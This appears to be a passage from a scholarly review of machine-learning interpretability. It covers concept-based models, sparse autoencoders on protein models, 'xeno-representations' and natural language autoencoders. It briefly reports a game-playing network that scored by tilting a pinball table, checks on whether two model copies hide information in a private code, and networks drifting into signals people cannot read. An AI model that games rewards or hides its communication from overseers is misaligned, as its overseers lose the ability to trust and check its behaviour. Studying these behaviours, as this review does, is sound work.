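Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, state that readable models now perform about as well as deep networks, but they cite papers from 2018 to 2022 and make no new measurements. Their contribution is to define a model as interpretable to someone if that person, given the same input in their own terms, would reason their way to the same output. Checking every possible input is infeasible even for tiny pictures, because an image of 100 black or white pixels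 has about 10³⁰ possible versions. They propose checking a small set of concepts that contain everything relevant to the answer. People already had such a set for the pneumonia table, but no one has shown that the concepts people use for photographs contain everything a good classifier needs, and the experiments with relabeled photos suggest that they do not.

No recent comparison for images or text seems to be as broad as TabArena. The available evidence, from adversarial training of image classifiers and from running language models through autoencoders, suggests that making features more readable does reduce accuracy. No readable model comes close to a large language model at predicting text.

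### Prediction and understanding in science

In science, a model's accuracy is often less important than what people can learn from it. Neuroscientists build models that predict how a brain cell responds to an image or to a movement of the arm. Until recently, the most accurate ones were mostly simple weighted sums, so they also helped scientists understand the brain. Neural networks now predict the responses much better, but Chirimuuta (2020) argues in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* that they provide less understanding.

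She uses a test that the philosopher Henk de Regt adapted from the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Under this test, a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Suppose a model calculates a visual cell's response as twice the light at the center of its field of view minus the light around it. A scientist can tell at once that a bright spot on a dark background will excite the cell more than an evenly lit screen. The scientist would have to run a trained network to find out how it responds to each.

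The simple models are false, since the responses of real cells are far from linear. Chirimuuta accepts this, but thinks that understanding often comes from simplified pictures rather than literally true ones. Shmueli, by contrast, thinks an explanatory model should be as close to the real mechanism as possible. A scientist who followed both would want three models of a visual cell: the most accurate predictor, one that is as true as possible, and one that people can reason with. Chirimuuta limits her claim to models of what brain cells compute, and it may not hold for other sciences.

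Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, rejected the idea of such a trade-off in 2022. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), quotes her as writing that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena". In her view, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, rather than the model's opacity, limits understanding.

The pneumonia case supports part of this. The asthma rule was transparent, but it was misleading until somebody used knowledge of hospitals from outside the model to connect it to what happened in intensive care. People had a reason to look for that connection only because they could read the rule. The networks may have contained the same pattern, but nobody would have known what evidence to ask for. Opacity may not prevent understanding in principle, but it makes the missing evidence much harder to find.

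Beisbart tries to reconcile the two sides, using the example of networks that forecast the weather. In 2021 Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to predict four quantities, including air temperature, across the globe. Their forecasts used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather and were only slightly worse than those of a leading European center. Later networks did better than traditional models.

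Suppose one of these networks correctly predicts a storm. Beisbart asks whether a scientist who relies on it understands why the storm happened. Drawing on several philosophical accounts, he says that understanding requires an explanation that is at least roughly correct, such as an argument from a law of nature or a cause. The scientist must also accept the explanation, have good grounds for accepting it, and be able to reason with it. The network could provide all this only if it contained the explanation. It might, but scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they can't accept the explanation or use it.

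Beisbart's argument applies to ordinary networks that people use only for their outputs. He agrees that a network can contribute to understanding when scientists treat it as a source of clues in a larger investigation, as in the work on sex differences in the retina. This approach requires someone to recognize the feature the network uses, so it fails if the network succeeds by using a real feature that people have no concept for. Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem.

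## Protein structures, language models and features without a human concept

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, opens with AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest it far outperformed about 100 rival methods, and in two thirds of the test cases its predictions were accurate to within the error of the laboratory measurements. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. (The remark dates from January 2020, so it was about the first AlphaFold.)

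AlphaFold2 combined the type of network behind language models with information about proteins' evolutionary history and geometry. Two specialists who read the full description of its design were slightly disappointed to find mostly known ideas, very well engineered. But one can't tell from the design what the network learned about proteins in training. Boge uses AlphaFold2 only as an illustration and takes his evidence from image networks and physics.

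### Concepts and their stand-ins

Boge doubts that current networks have concepts. A person with the concept of a dog can use it in new situations, connect it with other concepts and revise it. Boge proposes that networks instead have functional concept proxies, which do the same job as concepts in one set of tasks but fail at some task outside that set.

Boge gives the example of a network that generates pictures. Researchers found hidden units associated with trees, and as they switched off more of these units, fewer trees appeared in the pictures. These units functioned as a concept when the network drew trees. But other units produced meaningless grayish-violet smudges. Boge argues that nobody with a concept of a bed would associate beds with such smudges, so the network had probably just learned which pixels tend to occur together.

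That argument isn't decisive, since a person can draw hands badly and still know what a hand is. But the Actually Smart Hans Problem doesn't depend on the argument, because a network could discover things we don't understand whether it has full concepts or only proxies that are good enough for prediction. Boge thinks proxies make the problem worse, because a network that has only proxies can't explain its discovery.

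His clearest case of a proxy for a scientific concept is SciNet, a network that predicted a pendulum's future position from its past positions. The information about those past positions had to pass through three hidden units. The activation of one matched the damping constant in the physicists' equation, another matched the spring constant, and the third hardly varied. The researchers could see this because they already knew which two constants to plot the activations against. In a field where nobody had thought of those constants, the activations would have looked like arbitrary numbers.

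### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. A network has a Clever Hans problem if it relies on features that stop working outside its training and test data. Boge describes a network that got superhuman scores at a pinball video game without using the flippers. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch. A real machine would soon have ended the game for tilting.

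In the Actually Smart Hans Problem, a network's features hold across large sets of data and lead to correct scientific predictions, but people can't recognize them. Researchers then can't say why the network succeeds or build a theory of their own that does as well. Testing on data from a new source can expose a Clever Hans because its performance drops, but it can't expose an Actually Smart Hans, which keeps giving the right answers.

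Boge thinks this is likely to happen but presents no confirmed case. The closest he comes is a 2014 study in which networks searched simulated particle collisions for a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson. Physicists usually analyze collisions using "high-level" quantities, such as the mass of a decayed particle. They calculate these from "low-level" measurements, such as momentum perpendicular to the beam. A deep network did almost as well with the low-level measurements alone as with both kinds, but did worse with only the high-level quantities.

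The low-level measurements must therefore contain something useful that the physicists' chosen quantities leave out. It could be a quantity without a name, but it could equally be a familiar one that the physicists didn't include.

### Inside protein and genome models

Researchers have since looked inside networks like AlphaFold2. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) compares ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold2. The researchers wanted to know what makes a network predict that a stretch of protein will form a helix rather than a hairpin, in which the chain doubles back on itself. They copied activations from one run of a network into another and checked whether the predicted shape changed.

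All three networks worked in two stages. An early stage determined a shape from the sequence, and a later one refined it in a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The table was an approximate map of the distances between amino acids. When the researchers altered it, the predicted protein formed new contacts and hairpin-like shapes, so the networks do use the map. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to ESMFold and reaches a similar result, classifying 91% of what the table represents as geometric.

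Biologists already knew what a distance map is. The two stages might interest them more, but these are steps in a calculation, and a real protein may not fold in the same order.

Protein language models are harder to survey. They learn by filling in missing amino acids, much as a person might fill in missing words. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes training that hides about 15% of a sequence. Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder and check whether each one matches an entry in Swiss-Prot, a database of what biologists know about proteins.

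*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared features with 476 concepts from the database. In a model with three billion weights, features matched 233 of the concepts, while in one with eight million they matched only 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. The larger model therefore contained more that biologists could recognize. But each autoencoder had 20,480 features, and the study found at most 2,677 good matches between a feature and a concept, so at least 86% of the features matched none of the concepts.

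*RumiFold* (2026) reports almost the same share for a language model that folds proteins. The paper compared the features with more than 9,000 annotated concepts and could label 13.7% of the features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder. Most of the labeled features detect a family of proteins or a part that many proteins share.

By contrast, all 16,384 features of the protein model ESMC have descriptions in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 had written them, including 3,096 for structural motifs and 2,984 for places where other molecules bind.

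The models differ, but a gap this large must come largely from the labeling. A feature fails the database test if biologists know the property but nobody has recorded it for those proteins, which is why *RumiFold* calls its figures lower bounds. A language model will describe almost anything, and earlier work found that automatic labels can sound plausible even for networks with random weights. The results therefore don't show that 86% of the features match no human concept, or that people understand all 16,384.

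According to the review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), features in the DNA model Evo 2 correlate with exons (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps), introns (the parts it cuts out) and short sequences where regulating proteins attach, all of which are standard concepts in biology.

Matching features to a database can't show whether any of this was new to biologists, because it only finds what the database already contains. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* credits earlier work by Adams and colleagues with new insights into biological mechanisms. That is a weaker claim than finding a feature that requires a new concept, and there seems to be no confirmed case of such a feature. The unmatched features are the obvious place to look for one, and biologists could apply Buckner's intervention test to an unmatched feature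 by changing the amino acids that activate it.

### A stronger claim about language models

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call M the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H the subset that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The remainder, X = M \ H, contains the xeno-representations. To count as a representation, a distinction has to track some regularity reliably and play a reproducible part in the model's computation, which rules out arbitrary ways of sorting the model's activations.

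Pierucci and colleagues ask what lies halfway between love and hate. People might say ambivalence or indifference, but nobody has an answer for what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A language model represents both as lists of numbers, so a midpoint can always be calculated by averaging them. They point out that this midpoint would matter only if the model treated it as a stable state and used it.

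Whether a feature lacks a human concept depends on what counts as one. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, the set of human concepts keeps growing. For example, "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, but children can learn it now.

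If X contains whatever people currently have no concept for, it is surely not empty, but its members can leave it as soon as someone works them out. Boge describes essentially this situation. Pierucci and colleagues sometimes seem to mean something stronger, a distinction that people are incapable of grasping. But one of their examples fits only the weaker reading. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, while English has one, yet English speakers can easily learn the difference.

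Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. His evidence includes the fact that what a network learns for one task often helps with another, which suggests human concepts, and adversarial examples, which show that classifiers also rely on patterns people don't use. But people may still be able to understand a pattern they don't use. For example, the made-up pattern of slightly brighter and darker pixels described earlier can be explained in one sentence, even though it is invisible.

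### Finding what one searches for

If language models contain such distinctions, it is puzzling that nobody has reported one. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Their explanation is that researchers have mostly looked for human concepts. Training a classifier on a model's activations requires examples that somebody has labeled, and finding a direction for a personality trait requires describing the trait first. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but researchers usually judge it by the features that people can name afterwards.

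Suppose a model uses 1,000 distinctions, and people have concepts for only 500 of them. If researchers look for 100 familiar concepts and find 90, their success rate is 90%. It would still be 90% if the model didn't use the other 500 distinctions.

This is a good reason not to treat past successes as a representative sample, but researchers do sometimes find features they weren't looking for. They found waves in the clock-arithmetic network, and a feature that responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, by examining the networks rather than searching for a known concept. Both have short explanations. Two cases can't show that all unexpected features have short explanations, particularly since researchers are more likely to publish the ones they can explain.

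Pierucci and colleagues therefore want to start from the model and leave the question of meaning until later. A candidate has to meet three conditions:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly, across a defined range of inputs.
2. Changing it has a specific, reproducible effect on the model's computation or behavior.
3. Attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable answers, although the structure itself is stable.

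For the second condition, researchers should compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. They should also choose the candidate on one set of data and test it on another, because a search through thousands of structures and effects will produce some striking coincidences.

The first two conditions resemble Freiesleben's criteria for when part of a network represents a concept. That part must be active when the concept applies, and changing it must change the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. *RumiFold* has met only the first criterion, because its researchers have not yet switched any feature off. But checking the first criterion requires examples of the concept, and nobody can collect examples of a concept they don't have. Pierucci and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that the structure recur.

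The third condition is the weakest because it depends on how hard people have tried. Before anyone applied a Fourier transform to the clock-arithmetic network, its waves would have met all three conditions, since researchers could have located the activity and shown by ablation that it mattered, but failed to label it. The tests can show that people have not understood something, but not that they never will. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

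So far nobody has confirmed a candidate. The paper lists possible types, such as the "echoid" and the "latent attractor", but all are hypothetical. The echoid, which makes distant words more likely to share a certain letter, is odd but easy to describe, so by the strict definition it would not belong in X.

### Are there more distinctions than descriptions?

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, based on the sizes of infinite sets. In this argument, a property is any set of states that a hidden layer could be in. "The model is thinking about Paris" would be one property, but so would a random selection of states. If there are infinitely many states, there are more properties than finite descriptions.

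The proof is Georg Cantor's. One can number all finite descriptions, and so the properties they describe, for instance by listing the shortest first and those of equal length alphabetically. If one also numbers some of the states, one can define a new property that state 1 has exactly when it lacks property 1, state 2 has exactly when it lacks property 2, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so no finite description picks it out.

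The proof is correct, but it has little to do with neural networks. An idealized thermometer also has infinitely many possible readings, so most sets of its readings have no finite description either, yet nobody concludes from this that thermometers involve concepts people cannot understand.

Every distinction a trained network computes has a finite description, because the network's code is a finite text and its weights are a finite list of numbers, each stored with limited precision. For example, "the states in which neuron 12 of the next layer has an activation above 0.5, given this code and these weights" is long once the weights are written out, but it specifies one property exactly. None of the indescribable properties can therefore be in M, so the argument does not show that X has any members.

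Pierucci and colleagues partly anticipate this. They call the infinite set of states an idealization and say that for a real network, what matters is how long and complex the descriptions are. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Most of these properties take about 1,024 bits to specify.

But suppose another neuron takes the ten as inputs, using ten weights and a bias, each stored in 8 bits. Those 88 bits determine exactly when it switches on, so neurons of this kind can compute at most 2⁸⁸ of the properties, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Nearly all the properties with long descriptions are ones that no such neuron could compute.

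A finite description can still be useless to people. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take up 16 billion bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, and reading them out would not explain how the model works. The counting argument gives no reason to expect xeno-representations, but they could still exist. It is an open question whether the distinctions a model relies on can be described briefly enough, and in familiar enough terms, for people to follow.

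Something similar already happens in mathematics. Pierucci and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which OpenAI solved in September 2026 with around ten thousand cooperating agents. The solution came with a version for the proof checker Lean, so a computer can verify every line before anybody understands why the proof works.

### How much can be put into words?

Two methods from Anthropic come close to measuring how much of a language model's activity people can express in words. The first builds on the J-lens described earlier, which gives each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and call the set of all such sums the J-space.

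The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Even when Gurnee and colleagues took the activations for concepts that have ordinary names, typically only 6% to 7% of the variance was in the J-space. The variance outside the J-space can therefore still represent concepts that people have words for.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude read a passage in Spanish while researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, and chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model was still using information about the text's language that was no longer in its J-space.

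Grammar gives similar results. When Claude had to predict the next word of a story in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" was not among the words the lens picked up. The word did appear when Claude was asked when the events took place. The J-space seems to contain what a model is ready to report or reason with. Some of what is outside it may be alien to people, but much of it is ordinary information, such as the tense of a story.

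The second method produces whole descriptions instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a language model. The first describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the variance of the activations, so always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

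Initial training on summaries of the model's input text brought the two copies' score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To test whether the copies were passing information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

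Editing the descriptions can also change what the model does. While Claude was completing a rhyme about a carrot and a hungry rabbit, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, made matching edits throughout, and turned the edited text back into a change in the activation. Claude changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

An activation depends only on the text that the model has read so far, so a description that quoted this text in full would let the second copy recompute the activation almost exactly without explaining anything about it. A score of 0.7 therefore does not necessarily mean that people can put 70% of an activation into words. Scores were also still rising slowly with more training, so some of the missing 30% comes from the method and not from any limit of language.

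The descriptions are also unreliable on details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specifics, and that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred across neighboring words.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a more basic doubt about whether the descriptions fit the text. The post counts a description as implausible if, for example, it says that a baking recipe is about dogs. Training raised the share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7% when the two copies started with implausible ones, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% when they started with more plausible ones. Rewarding reconstruction apparently does little to make descriptions fit the text, so their readability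 may come mainly from the practice on summaries.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found instead that descriptions became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The post's results may not carry over to larger models, and its authors say their doubts depend on whether the results do.

Both methods show that much of a model's activity has some connection to human language, as one would expect after training on human text, but neither estimates the size of X.

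### Do separately trained networks agree?

If networks with different designs and training data all arrived at the same features, those features would probably reflect the world rather than the quirks of one network. People live in the same world, so they might recognize these features too. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Ronge and colleagues mention, is that language models and other cognitive systems converge on concepts similar to ours. They also cite a review according to which there is no principled reason to expect this, and features could become harder to interpret as models grow. Of the protein models, however, the larger one had features for more of the known concepts.

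Researchers disagree about how far networks converge even with one another. As Pierucci and colleagues recount, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical picture of reality even if they learn from different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić then corrected the similarity measures for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall agreement, though the models still agreed on which items are close neighbors. Their Aristotelian representation hypothesis is that models converge on these neighbor relationships.

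Suppose two networks both place "cat" next to "dog" and "car" next to "truck", but one places the animals near the vehicles and the other places them far from the vehicles. The neighbors are the same in both networks, but the overall layout differs. The matching neighbors are still useful to someone looking for shared features, because items that stay together in many networks probably have something in common.

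The protein networks also give evidence of a limited kind of convergence. *Two Stages of Folding* found the same two stages and the same kind of distance map in all three. But all three had the same task and kept a similar table of pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an image network and a text network would be.

Even if networks converged completely, people might not be able to understand what they share. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could arrive at the same distinction while people have no concept for it. Something like this happened on a small scale with the waves in the clock-arithmetic networks. Agreement between networks makes it less likely that a feature is an accident, so it would make a candidate for X more interesting.

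Training on human text pulls a language model towards human categories, so networks that train mainly with one another may be the best place to look for other categories. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which cooperating networks invented signals that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. In another experiment, networks that had first learned a human language drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for success at a task. An unreadable signal can still have a familiar meaning. If two networks use a string that looks meaningless to people for "red square", people can understand it from a translation without learning a new concept.
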